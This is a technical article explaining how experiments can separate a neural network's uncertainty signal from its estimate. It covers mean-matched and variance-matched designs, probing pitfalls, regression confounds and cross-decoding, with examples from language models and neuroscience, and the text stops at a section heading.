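# Separating a neural network's uncertainty from its estimate: experiments that hold the mean or the variance fixed

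## The estimate, its variance and the evidence behind it

A neural network's uncertainty is the extent to which an input leaves the right answer open for the network. Researchers look for signs of it inside the network because a system that can flag its doubtful answers is safer to rely on. A network consists of layers of simple units, each of which computes one number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. A unit that responds differently to easy and hard inputs may not be responding to uncertainty, because those inputs usually differ in other ways too. The more careful experiments therefore vary either the uncertainty or the expected answer while keeping the other fixed.

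A concrete case shows why this is necessary. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, gave olympiad-style maths problems to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. They fitted a formula that predicts each problem's difficulty rating from the activations at its last token (a word or word fragment). Then they looked at the attention heads of the final layer, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Four heads pushed the predicted rating up more on hard problems than on easy ones, and four others did the opposite. Yoon, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier*, selected single units by comparing their average activation on easier and harder problems, and used those units to decide how many times a model should attempt a problem. This cut the number of attempts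 by up to 87 percent compared with always making forty. For saving computation it hardly matters what the units track. It matters a good deal if someone wants to call the signal uncertainty, because a unit that responds more to hard inputs could be tracking any of these:

- the estimate, meaning the single value the network gives, or would give, as its best answer (hard problems may simply have larger answers);
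- stimulus strength, a physical property of the input, such as the contrast of a photograph, that drives responses up or down as a whole;
- difficulty, the probability of error on the task, which depends on the estimate and its uncertainty together;
- the uncertainty itself.

Lee and colleagues tested some of the alternative explanations. In Qwen, their difficulty score had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings. When they controlled for prompt length, topic and the spread of the model's probabilities over its first output token, the correlation fell to 0.10. The remaining correlation was higher in two other models, at 0.43 and 0.29. Most of the relation in Qwen therefore overlapped with the alternative explanations, and a statistical control cannot identify which of them was responsible.

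### The predictive distribution

A system's predictive distribution, p(y | x), gives the probability it assigns to each possible answer y for a given input x. The estimate is usually the mean of this distribution, μ. The distribution's variance, σ² = E[(y − μ)²], is the average squared distance of the possible answers from the mean, and the standard deviation σ is its square root. Entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), is another measure of spread. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely, and it works for answers that are not numbers, such as the names of animals.

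Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the choice between variance and entropy depends on what the system has to do. If the system must give one number a and is penalized by the squared error, its expected penalty is σ² + (a − μ)². The best answer is therefore the mean, which leaves an expected penalty equal to the variance. If it must instead report a whole distribution and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, its best report is p itself, and the expected penalty is the entropy.

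Entropy and standard deviation can disagree. One weather forecast might put half its probability on 20 degrees and half on 21, while another splits it evenly between 5 and 36. Both have a mean of 20.5 degrees and an entropy of one bit, but the standard deviation is 0.5 degrees in the first and 15.5 in the second. In their neuroscience review *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2023) describe entropy's insensitivity to the distance between values as a possible disadvantage.

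A system also doesn't need to represent either measure as a separate number. *Confidence as Bayesian Probability* (Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen, 2015) distinguishes distributional confidence, which is implicit in a pattern of activity that encodes a whole distribution, from summary confidence, a single number that a later stage computes from that pattern. A search for a single unit whose activity rises with uncertainty can detect only summary confidence.

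Meyniel and colleagues also insist that confidence is always about something, and much confusion comes from not specifying what. A gardener at dusk may be unsure whether the thermometer shows two degrees or three, whether frost has already formed in the far bed, how often such an evening ends in frost, and whether it will freeze tonight. Neuroscientists treat these as uncertainty about a sensory reading, a present state, a rule and an outcome, respectively. Even a gardener who knew the rule exactly, say that three such evenings in ten end in frost, would still be unsure whether it will freeze tonight.

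### Noise, ambiguity and amount of evidence

Uncertainty about the same quantity can also have different origins. Noise is random variation in the input or the target that leaves the answer partly undetermined. For example, someone weighing a letter on a trembling kitchen scale may get 49 grams, then 52, then 50. Ambiguity arises when a clean input is compatible with several answers. The message "see you at seven" could mean morning or evening, and rereading it will not settle which. The amount of evidence is the number of observations behind an estimate, regardless of their values. A restaurant's four-star average, for example, may come from 4 reviews or from 400.

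The letter on the scale shows the difference between noise and amount of evidence. Suppose the readings have independent errors and follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution around the true weight, with a standard deviation of s = 2 grams. The variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of n readings has variance n·s². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², so the average has variance s²/n and standard deviation s/√n. If s is known and there is no other information about the letter, the variance for predicting the next reading is s² + s²/n, where s² comes from the noise and s²/n from the limited number of readings.

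| Number of readings | Spread of single readings (g) | Uncertainty of their average (g) | Uncertainty about the next reading (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.01 |

Going from 4 readings to 100 cuts the standard error of the average to a fifth, but the scale's noise stays the same, so the uncertainty about the next reading shrinks by only a tenth. A network that learns to predict the next reading therefore gains little from tracking the number of readings, n, and an experimenter who looks for a change in its predictive distribution may see almost none.

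### How the total variance splits

The sum s² + s²/n is a special case of a general rule, the law of total variance. Let D be the data so far and θ a hypothesis about how the inputs produce the answers. Then

Var(y | x, D) = E_θ[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var_θ(E[y | x, θ]).

The total predictive variance is the average noise variance across the hypotheses plus the variance of their means. If two equally plausible hypotheses give the letter's mean weight as 48 and 52 grams, each with a noise variance of 4, the variance of the means is also 4, so the total is 8.

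Machine-learning researchers call the noise term aleatoric and the term for uncertainty about the mean epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, attribute epistemic uncertainty to the state of the learning system rather than to randomness in the world. The split is exact, but *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out that it summarises uncertainty through variances alone, so it can miss the shape of a distribution with two peaks. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) writes the same equation for a language model that learns from examples in its prompt, with the examples as D. Computing the two terms normally requires samples of θ, which are hard to get from a language model because its set of hypotheses is at best implicit. When the answer is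 yes or no, the mean is a probability, so uncertainty about it is called second-order uncertainty, and the total variance depends only on the mean.

In practice the two terms are hard to separate. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a critique of the whole distinction, cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two terms had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. On inputs like those, a unit that followed one term would also appear to follow the other.

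### Uncertainty belongs to an observer

Walker and colleagues define uncertainty as a property of an observer's belief, namely the information the observer lacks about some feature of the world after inferring it from the input. The input itself has contrast, length and pixel values, but no uncertainty. The observer infers the feature using an assumed model of how the world generates inputs, and that model may be wrong.

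Suppose two people see the same four readings of the letter. One assumes independent errors and gets an uncertainty of 1 gram. The other has heard that somebody dropped the scale, and also allows for an error that is the same in every reading, with a standard deviation of 3 grams. The second person's uncertainty is √(1 + 9), or about 3.2 grams, and even a hundred readings would not bring it below 3 grams.

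What counts as noise depends on the assumed model. A coin toss is chance for most purposes, but *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) notes that the uncertainty becomes missing knowledge if we imagine a physical model that could predict the result from the starting conditions. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies fast approximations of deterministic engineering simulations, in which the same settings always produce the same result. Its method still fits a residual variance, which would ordinarily represent noise but here reflects the approximation's errors. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the dispute this causes. When a straight line is fitted to curved data, some researchers call the misfit irreducible because more data will not help the line, while others call it reducible because a curve would fit.

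An experimenter therefore cannot set a network's uncertainty directly. The experimenter can set the noise in an image or the number of examples in a prompt, then calculate how uncertain an ideal observer would be and use that as a proxy. Walker and colleagues give an example from brain research, in which Vilares and colleagues showed people clouds of dots and asked them to locate the centre of the distribution behind each cloud. The experimenters used the width of the cloud as their measure of uncertainty, and activity in early visual cortex rose with it. However, width is also a visible feature of the picture, and this comparison alone does not rule out that the activity was responding to that feature.

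Uncertainty calculated from the problem itself can be a poor proxy for a language model's uncertainty. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, and included the laboratory's floor area, which is irrelevant to the answer. The model always gave the correct answer, 36 joules. But as the stated floor area went from 10 to 80 square metres, the probability the model assigned to that answer fell to roughly a third of its earlier value, while the uncertainty calculated from the physics would have stayed the same.

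Bickford Smith and colleagues distinguish between the uncertainty in a model's predictions, the spread in the data, and the model's accuracy. For example, a network can predict a variance of 1 where the data have a variance of 4, and also predict the wrong mean.

### What a probe can settle

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations, without changing the network itself. The simplest kind is linear. Its output is ŷ = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Lee and colleagues' difficulty score is the output of such a probe. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the presence of information in the activations supports only limited conclusions, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how networks work internally.

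One weakness is that researchers don't know a network's true uncertainties, so they use substitutes as training targets. According to *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), confidence probes generally learn to predict whether the model's answer was right, which reflects difficulty as much as uncertainty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses how much people's answers to a question varied and how long people took to answer.

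A probe may also score well because the probe itself is powerful. *Excess Separability* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that a sufficiently flexible probe can recover any property that is computable from the input. The experimenter's proxy is usually such a property, so if a layer preserves the input, the probe can compute the proxy even if the network never does. Comparisons with simpler predictors therefore matter. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe to predict which physics problems would show the floor-area kind of instability, and it scored 0.760 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used only the entropy of the model's output probabilities scored 0.727, and the difference was too small to distinguish the two.

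Finding a quantity with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the parts of the network that correspond to the objects, yet replacing the activations there with those from another image left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, such swaps flipped the answer, although probes found little there. Lee and colleagues also intervened on the heads they had identified, turning the "hard" ones down and the "easy" ones up. In a DeepSeek model, this lowered the difficulty score of a separately trained probe by 0.65, against 0.07 for randomly chosen heads. In the Qwen model discussed earlier, random heads lowered the score more than the selected heads did, by 0.37 against 0.14.

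A probe can also succeed because of an accidental correlation in the dataset, which *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists among the known caveats about probes. Suppose that larger quantities in a dataset are also noisier, with a standard deviation that is always a tenth of the mean, as happens with many measuring instruments. A unit whose activation equals only the estimate then has a correlation of exactly 1 with the standard deviation, and a linear probe can recover the standard deviation from it without error. But if the experimenter holds the mean at 50 and raises the standard deviation from 2 to 8, the unit stays at 50.

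## Holding the mean fixed, then holding the variance fixed

A mean-matched design changes the variance while keeping the mean, or expected answer, fixed. The last example did this by raising the standard deviation from 2 to 8 with the mean at 50. In a variance-matched design, only the mean changes, for instance from 50 to 80 with the standard deviation at 2. A signal that represents the variance should change in the mean-matched design and stay the same in the variance-matched one. Several other signals can pass one of these tests, and a small task is enough to show which.

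### Four conditions and five signals

Suppose a network receives readings from one source and must predict whether the next one will be positive or negative. The readings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and there are enough of them for the network to work out both. When μ is above zero, the best answer is "positive", which is right with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

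Crossing means of 1 and 2 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 gives four conditions. Their accuracies are about 0.84, 0.98, 0.69 and 0.84, in the order of the table below. Each row shows a unit that responds to a different property of the input. The table uses the average squared reading, μ² + σ², for overall input strength.

| What the unit follows | μ = 1, σ = 1 | μ = 2, σ = 1 | μ = 1, σ = 2 | μ = 2, σ = 2 |
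|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, μ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Variance, σ² | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ratio, μ/σ | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Error probability | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Input strength, μ² + σ² | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

A mean-matched experiment holds μ at 1 and raises σ from 1 to 2. This rules out the unit that follows the mean, which stays at 1, but all the other units change. The ratio halves, the error probability roughly doubles, and the input strength rises from 2 to 5. Someone who ran only this experiment could mistake any of these three for a signal of uncertainty.

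A variance-matched experiment at σ = 1 raises μ from 1 to 2. Of the five units, only the one that follows the variance stays the same. A unit that never responds to anything would also stay the same, so this design is not enough on its own either. And because a unit passes by not changing, the measurement has to be precise enough to detect a change if one occurred.

Together, the two experiments rule out every unit in the table except the variance unit, and they need only three of the four conditions. The fourth condition helps rule out signals that are not in the table. For example, a unit that switches on when the error probability exceeds 0.2 is on only at μ = 1, σ = 2, so it matches a variance detector in the first three columns. But at μ = 2 it stays off when σ rises from 1 to 2, whereas a variance detector switches on. A crossed design, which combines every mean with every standard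 deviation, can therefore distinguish the two.

Crossing also produces two useful pairs of conditions. The conditions with μ = σ = 1 and μ = σ = 2 have the same error probability but variances of 1 and 4. The other two conditions have the same input strength and also have variances of 1 and 4. These pairs can't replace the other comparisons. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions*, a study of human choices, defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the distance from the category boundary divided by the variance. By that definition, the two conditions of equal accuracy have ratios of 1 and 0.5, so a unit that follows this ratio would respond differently to them. The variance-matched comparison would reveal that the unit's response also depends on μ, because the ratio doubles when μ does.

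Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained probes to read from Llama-2-7B's activations how widely its predictions of the next number in a series would spread. For each series, they sampled 100 predictions and divided the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the samples) by the median. The probes' values agreed closely with the sampled ones. But three series with the same interquartile range of 2 and medians of 5, 10 and 20 would have ratios of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so a probe could partly predict the ratio from the median alone. The probes' 90 percent intervals are better evidence, since they contained between 90.5 and 91.3 percent of the model's samples on synthetic data. However, an average over all series doesn't show whether the intervals widen correctly when the median is fixed.

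### Experiments that ran one or both designs

O'Neill and Schultz (2018), in *Predictive coding of the statistical parameters of uncertain rewards by orbitofrontal neurons*, used both designs while recording from single neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets that responds to rewards. Cues on a screen signalled how much juice to expect. Three risky cues each signalled two equally likely amounts, always with a mean of 0.3 millilitres but with a standard deviation of 0.03, 0.06 or 0.12. Three safe cues signalled exactly 0.18, 0.30 or 0.42 millilitres.

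Of the 126 neurons that responded to the cues, 42 had activity that varied with the expected amount and 13 had activity that varied with the risk. Only 5 of those 13 responded to risk alone. The others also responded to the expected amount, the probability of the reward, or both. The design did not pair every mean with every standard deviation. For example, no cue combined a mean of 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.12. It is therefore unclear whether a neuron that responded to risk at a mean of 0.3 millilitres would do so at another mean.

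*Learning-induced uncertainty reduction in perceptual decisions is task-dependent* (Yang, Wu and Li, 2014) has a similar gap. It showed people pictures of patterns made from pairs of dots. One set varied the pattern's angle between radial and circular, with every pair aligned to the pattern. The other set varied the share of aligned pairs from 5 to 48 percent, but only for purely radial and purely circular patterns. No picture had both an intermediate angle and unaligned pairs.

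Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017), in *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, fully crossed the two variables. Their participants saw eight coloured shapes and judged whether the average colour was more red or more blue. The average was either near the boundary or far from it, and the eight colours were either similar or varied, giving the same four conditions as the table. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* confirms in a later analysis that confidence can differ between conditions of equal accuracy in such experiments.

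Timing can also help separate uncertainty from the estimate. In *Sub-second Dopamine and Serotonin Signaling in Human Striatum during Perceptual Decision-Making*, people watched moving dots and then judged their direction against a reference that appeared only after the dots had gone. The share of dots moving together varied independently of the distance between their direction and the reference. While the dots were on the screen, no brain signal could depend on that distance, because the participants had not yet seen the reference.

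### Mean-preserving spreads

Economists had a version of the mean-matched design much earlier. O'Neill and Schultz (2015), in *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, describe their risky cues as a mean-preserving spread. The term comes from Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, who wanted to define when one random quantity is more variable than another. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution outwards on both sides while keeping the mean the same.

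Suppose X and Y are two lottery tickets with the same mean payout. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- a sequence of mean-preserving spreads turns the distribution of X into that of Y, at least to any desired degree of approximation;
- Y has the same distribution as X plus noise that averages zero for every value of X;
- no risk-averse person, meaning one whose utility function is concave, would prefer Y to X.

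A larger variance at the same mean does not guarantee any of these. Suppose one ticket pays 8 or 12 with equal probability, and another pays 9 with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1. Both have a mean of 10, and their variances are 4 and 9. The second ticket has the larger variance but a better worst case, so it cannot be a spread of the first, and a person who only worries about getting less than 9 would choose it.

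The same can happen in an experiment on a network. An experimenter who raises the variance with a few extreme values on one side also changes the distribution's shape, and a unit that tracks the lowest likely value could then move in the opposite direction from the variance. Adding independent Gaussian noise with mean zero, by contrast, always produces a mean-preserving spread.

### Which mean to match

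So far, "the mean" has been the mean of the source that generates the readings. An experimenter could instead match the mean of the readings the network receives, or the estimate it forms from them.

When lists are short, a list's average can differ noticeably from the mean μ of the distribution it was drawn from. The average of eight independent readings has a standard error of σ/√8, which is 0.35 when σ is 1 and 0.71 when σ is 2. Over many lists these averages still centre on μ, but the mean of their squares is μ² + σ²/8, which depends on σ. A unit that responds to the square of a list's average ignores the spread within each list, yet at μ = 1 its mean response rises by a third, from 1.125 to 1.5, when σ doubles from 1 to 2.

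The remedy is to subtract each list's average, divide by the list's standard deviation, then multiply by the desired σ and add the desired μ. Boldt and colleagues controlled their colours similarly, so that the eight shapes on each trial closely matched the intended mean and variance. Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) did the same in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, and presented each combination of mean and variance equally often.

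Uncertainty is harder to control in images, because random pixel noise can make a picture clearer or more misleading. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2009), in *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System*, hid left- or right-leaning striped patches in such noise and calculated how uncertain an ideal observer would be about each image. If each pixel is a dimension, each image is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the ideal observer's uncertainty depends only on the point's distance from the plane halfway between the two clean patches. In one experiment, they generated images at chosen distances from this plane. In another, they mirrored an image to make a second one with different pixels but the same uncertainty, and equalized the contrast so that observers could not use it as a cue.

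Even when the readings are identical, the network's estimate may not be. The reason is shrinkage, the movement of an estimate towards what the observer expected beforehand as the evidence gets weaker. Suppose an unknown quantity has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observer gets one reading x with Gaussian noise of variance v. The best estimate weights the prior and the reading by the inverses of their variances:

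estimate = (0/1 + x/v) / (1/1 + 1/v) = x/(1 + v), with remaining variance v/(1 + v).

| Reading | Noise variance | Estimate | Remaining variance | Probability that the sign is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.13 |

If the reading stays at 2 while the noise variance goes from 1 to 4, the estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.4. The activation of a unit that encodes the negative of the estimate would rise, and an experimenter could easily mistake it for an uncertainty signal. Raising the reading to 5 brings the estimate back to 1.0, but then a unit that follows the raw reading goes from 2 to 5. When the noise level changes, the experimenter can hold the reading or the estimate fixed but not both, unless the reading equals the prior mean, because shrinkage doesn't move a reading that is already there.

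Comparing all three rows avoids this problem. A unit that follows the remaining variance rises when only the noise changes, then stays the same when the reading goes from 2 to 5. A unit that follows the raw reading stays the same at the first change and rises at the second, while the estimate falls and then recovers. Error probability falls from 0.33 to 0.13 between the last two rows, although the remaining variance does not change.

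*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) describes how a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, could produce this kind of shrinkage. In one of its proofs, each layer moves a running prediction f towards the examples in the prompt and pulls it back towards zero in proportion to the noise variance v. With a single example y at the same input and a prior variance of 1, the two movements balance when y − f = v·f, which gives the formula above, f = y/(1 + v). The final step outputs the mean and a variance, both calculated with the same v. The proof builds v into the weights by hand, so a trained network could work differently.

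An experimenter rarely knows what prior a network has learned, so the practical solution is to measure the network's answer and adjust the input until the answer reaches the desired value. If a language model gives a range of numbers, its answer can be measured by sampling, as Piskorz and colleagues did. The average of 100 samples has a standard error of a tenth of their standard deviation, which limits how closely two conditions can match. The same problem occurs outside noisy readings, as estimates also shrink when there are few examples and image classifiers can drift towards a constant answer on corrupted images.

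The monkeys' preferences show the same difficulty. O'Neill and Schultz held the average amount of juice fixed, but its value to the monkeys still varied with risk. In their 2015 account, the monkeys preferred a risky cue to a safe one with the same mean, and this preference grew stronger as the risk increased. The safe cues helped separate risk from value, because a neuron that only followed the monkeys' preferences should also have responded differently to larger and smaller safe amounts. Of 126 neurons, 16 correlated with risk, 42 with value and 7 with both.

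*Neural Network Mechanisms Underlying Stimulus Driven Variability Reduction* describes a different use of "mean matching" in neuroscience, where researchers select neurons so that average firing rates have the same distribution in two conditions, then compare how much the responses vary between trials. This matches the mean of the neural response rather than the mean of the answer. A similar precaution makes sense for artificial networks if the proposed uncertainty signal is the spread of their activations, because that spread can change with the number in the input. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) measured the spread across sentences containing numbers in three language models and found that it fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent from the smallest numbers to the largest.

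### Matched pairs or regression

One common analysis compares matched pairs, such as the two conditions with equal accuracy. The other, regression, fits a formula like r = b₀ + b₁μ + b₂σ to the responses r in all conditions and treats b₂ as the effect of σ at constant μ.

Comparing matched pairs of conditions requires no assumption about the shape of the response, but good matches are hard to get. Boldt and colleagues adjusted their two intermediate conditions for each participant until the ratio of response time to accuracy was nearly equal, at 735 and 722 milliseconds. Participants were still slower and more accurate in one condition than in the other. Desender and colleagues readjusted the colours after every block, but small, consistent differences in performance remained, so they did not rely on the matched pair for their main analyses.

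De Gardelle and Mamassian (2015), in *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, showed people dots whose directions of motion had a standard deviation of 5 or 25 degrees, and adjusted the mean direction separately at each level to keep accuracy the same. They first compared pairs of trials whose difficulty differed by less than one unit of each person's threshold. Then they fitted a regression to all pairs, with one term for the difference in signal-to-noise ratio and another for which trial was noisier. The two analyses agreed. The regression was a useful check because matching trials to within one threshold unit is rather loose.

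Regression uses all the data, but people often read too much into its coefficients. For the error-probability unit in the first table, the formula gives a b₁ of −0.14 and a b₂ of +0.14. The effect of σ remains after controlling for the mean, even though the unit tracks difficulty. A variance signal therefore needs a b₁ close to zero as well as a nonzero b₂. *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes* found risk signals in 99 of 483 neurons in the monkey amygdala, a deeper brain structure, using a regression that also included the size, probability and expected value of the reward. For one neuron, the p-value was 0.014 for risk and between 0.11 and 0.90 for the other variables. This is consistent with a pure risk signal, but a p-value of 0.11 doesn't show that an effect is zero.

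Linear regression has a further problem with curved responses. Imagine a unit whose activation is μ², with no sensitivity to σ at all, in an experiment with three conditions:

| μ | σ | Activation, μ² | 4μ + σ − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 |

Here μ and σ are uncorrelated, yet the regression fits perfectly with a coefficient of 1 on σ, because σ happens to have the same pattern as the small residuals left by the straight-line fit to μ. Experiments that vary the probability of a reward are prone to this problem. As *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty* illustrates, the expected reward rises linearly with probability while the variance rises and then falls, so a neuron with a curved response to expected reward can appear to follow variance.

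Complete crossing solves the problem for the source mean. If each of the three means occurs equally often with σ = 1 and σ = 2, the coefficient on σ is zero for any unit that depends only on μ, however its response to μ curves. When crossing isn't possible, the regression can include a separate term for each level of the mean instead of a straight line. But shrinkage can bring the problem back, because even when readings are perfectly crossed with noise levels, the estimates are smaller when there is more noise. The analysis should therefore control for the network's own estimate.

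### Testing on new combinations

Probes need one more safeguard, because success on the conditions a probe was trained on is weak evidence that the layer contains a general signal of variance. A layer with hundreds of units has so many dimensions that a linear probe can usually fit any labels to the average activations of four conditions. It could learn the standard deviations, but it could just as easily learn to put μ = σ = 1 and μ = σ = 2 in one group and the other two conditions in another.

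A larger grid allows a better test. With five means and five standard deviations, the experimenter can leave five of the 25 combinations out of training while still including every mean and every standard deviation. A probe should succeed on the missing combinations if it has found a signal of σ that works the same way at every mean, but it will fail if it has learned a separate answer for each combination. A random test set from the same source can't replace this test, because if the noise is always a tenth of the mean in the training set, it will be a tenth of the mean in the test set too.

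The same applies when uncertainty has more than one cause. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) probes transformers that weight the results of scientific studies by their reliability. Each result's variance is the sum of sampling variance and between-study variance. Sampling variance typically made up 31 percent of the total in the original data and 71 percent in a shifted test set. A probe that tracked only between-study variance could do fairly well on the original data but should do much worse after the shift.

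Piskorz and colleagues also tested their probes on new data. On real-world series, the 90 percent intervals covered 88.5 percent of the language model's samples when the training data included other series from the same datasets, 82.1 percent on datasets left out of training, and 67.7 percent when the probes were trained only on synthetic series. They suspect that coverage fell mainly because of the range of scales, as the model's predictions ran from about a thousandth to ten trillion. The new series differed in their medians, spreads and patterns all at once, so we can't tell from the drop whether the probes had confused spread with size. Testing the probes on new combinations of medians and spreads that had each appeared in training would show whether they had.

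## What a signal must do to count as uncertainty

The two designs show whether a signal follows the variance when an experimenter changes it in one particular way. A signal could pass both tests and still respond only to that one cause of uncertainty, or to uncertainty of every kind, or have no effect on anything the network does. The full argument that a signal represents uncertainty about some quantity, such as the speed of an approaching car, has five premises:

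- the signal changes when the variance changes and the mean stays fixed;
- it stays the same when the mean changes and the variance stays fixed;
- it responds alike to equal uncertainty, whatever caused it;
- it concerns uncertainty about this quantity and not about another;
- later processing uses it.

A signal can meet some of the requirements for uncertainty and fail others. Suppose fog makes a car's speed hard to judge. A unit that measures fog would pass the mean-matched and variance-matched tests if the experimenter varied only the fog and the speed, but it would not respond if the experimenter dimmed the lights instead. The activity of a unit that reflects general alertness might rise in both fog and darkness, but also when the car's colour is hard to see. A unit that measured uncertainty about speed perfectly might still have no influence on the network's output.

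### Four criteria from neuroscience

Walker and colleagues judge claims about representations in the brain by four general criteria. Let r be the neural signal, x the feature it may represent, and y some other feature:

- sensitivity: r changes when x changes;
- specificity: r changes with x even when y stays fixed;
- invariance: r stays the same when y changes and x does not;
- functionality: r causes behaviour, such as a report of x or a decision that gives less weight to unreliable information.

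In *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, a theoretical paper on uncertainty in the brain, Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024) focus on what causes uncertainty and what the uncertainty is about. They argue that an experiment that changes uncertainty in only one way cannot distinguish a signal of uncertainty from a signal of its cause. For example, someone who distrusts their judgement of a car's speed at night may be uncertain about the speed, or may simply have learned to discount such judgements in the dark. The table shows how the two sets of terms correspond.

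| What the signal must do | Criterion in Walker and colleagues | Term in Lippl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change with the variance at a fixed mean | Sensitivity, and specificity with respect to the mean | No separate term |
| Stay the same when only the mean changes | Invariance to the mean | No separate term |
| Respond alike to different causes of equal uncertainty | Invariance to the cause | Source invariance |
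| Concern this quantity and not another | Invariance to uncertainty about other quantities | Feature specificity |
| Affect later processing | Functionality | Probabilistic transfer (stricter) |

Probabilistic transfer means that a system can use the signal in a new task according to the rules of probability. Suppose a person learns from noise-free observations to report the square of a number. If the observations then become noisy, so that the number has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected square is μ² + σ² = 10. A person who squares the best guess answers 9, while one who answers 10 without further training has taken the uncertainty into account.

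How strict the four criteria are depends on the choice of x and y. According to Walker and colleagues, an experiment on rats by Masset and others meets all four. It measured a rat's confidence by how long the rat would wait for a reward, and found a matching signal in the orbitofrontal cortex that did not depend on which sense had supplied the evidence. But x was confidence in a choice, which depends on how far the evidence lies from the category boundary as well as on how noisy it is. The error-probability unit in the previous section could meet all four criteria in the same way, although it fails the variance-matched test.

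### Training on one cause and testing on another

Lippl and colleagues suggest testing for source invariance with cross-decoding. The experimenter trains a decoder, such as a linear probe, on data where only one cause of uncertainty varies, then tests it on data where a different cause varies.

In the kitchen scale example, the uncertainty of the letter's average reading, s/√n, depends on both the noise s and the number of readings n. The experimenter trains a reader to report this uncertainty, varying the noise but always taking four readings. In the test, the experimenter keeps the noise at 2 grams and varies the number of readings.

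| Stage | Noise, s (g) | Readings, n | Uncertainty (g) | Reader's answer from a unit that follows s | Reader's answer from a unit that follows s/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Training | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Test | 2 | 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In training, a reader can answer perfectly from either unit. In the test, the noise no longer changes, so the reader of the noise unit answers 1 gram every time.

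A failure is harder to interpret when a layer contains both units. They are equally useful in training, so a reader that keeps its weights small will split the weight equally between them, and its outputs in the test will be 0.75 and 1.5 grams instead of 0.5 and 2. The reader then fails even though the layer contains a signal of uncertainty, because training did not favor that signal over the other unit. This kind of failure is less likely when the reader is trained on several causes and tested on a new one, because a unit that follows a single cause then predicts poorly during training.

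Successful transfer between causes of uncertainty can also mislead if the causes share a side effect. Fog and darkness both reduce the contrast of an image, so a reader that relied on contrast could transfer from one to the other. Lippl and colleagues therefore give more weight to transfer between causes that seem to have nothing else in common. The reader's outputs must also have the right magnitude. A signal that rises twice as steeply with uncertainty from one cause as from the other can correlate perfectly with uncertainty in each case and still give different values for the same uncertainty.

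Source invariance comes in degrees. Lippl and colleagues set no minimum number of causes, and they accept that a population of neurons may also carry some information about the cause. They value invariance because an animal with separate signals for rain and darkness has to learn, for every task, how to respond to each combination of the two, while an animal with a single signal of uncertainty does not. A partly invariant signal brings part of that benefit.

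### Two causes of uncertainty in the visual cortex

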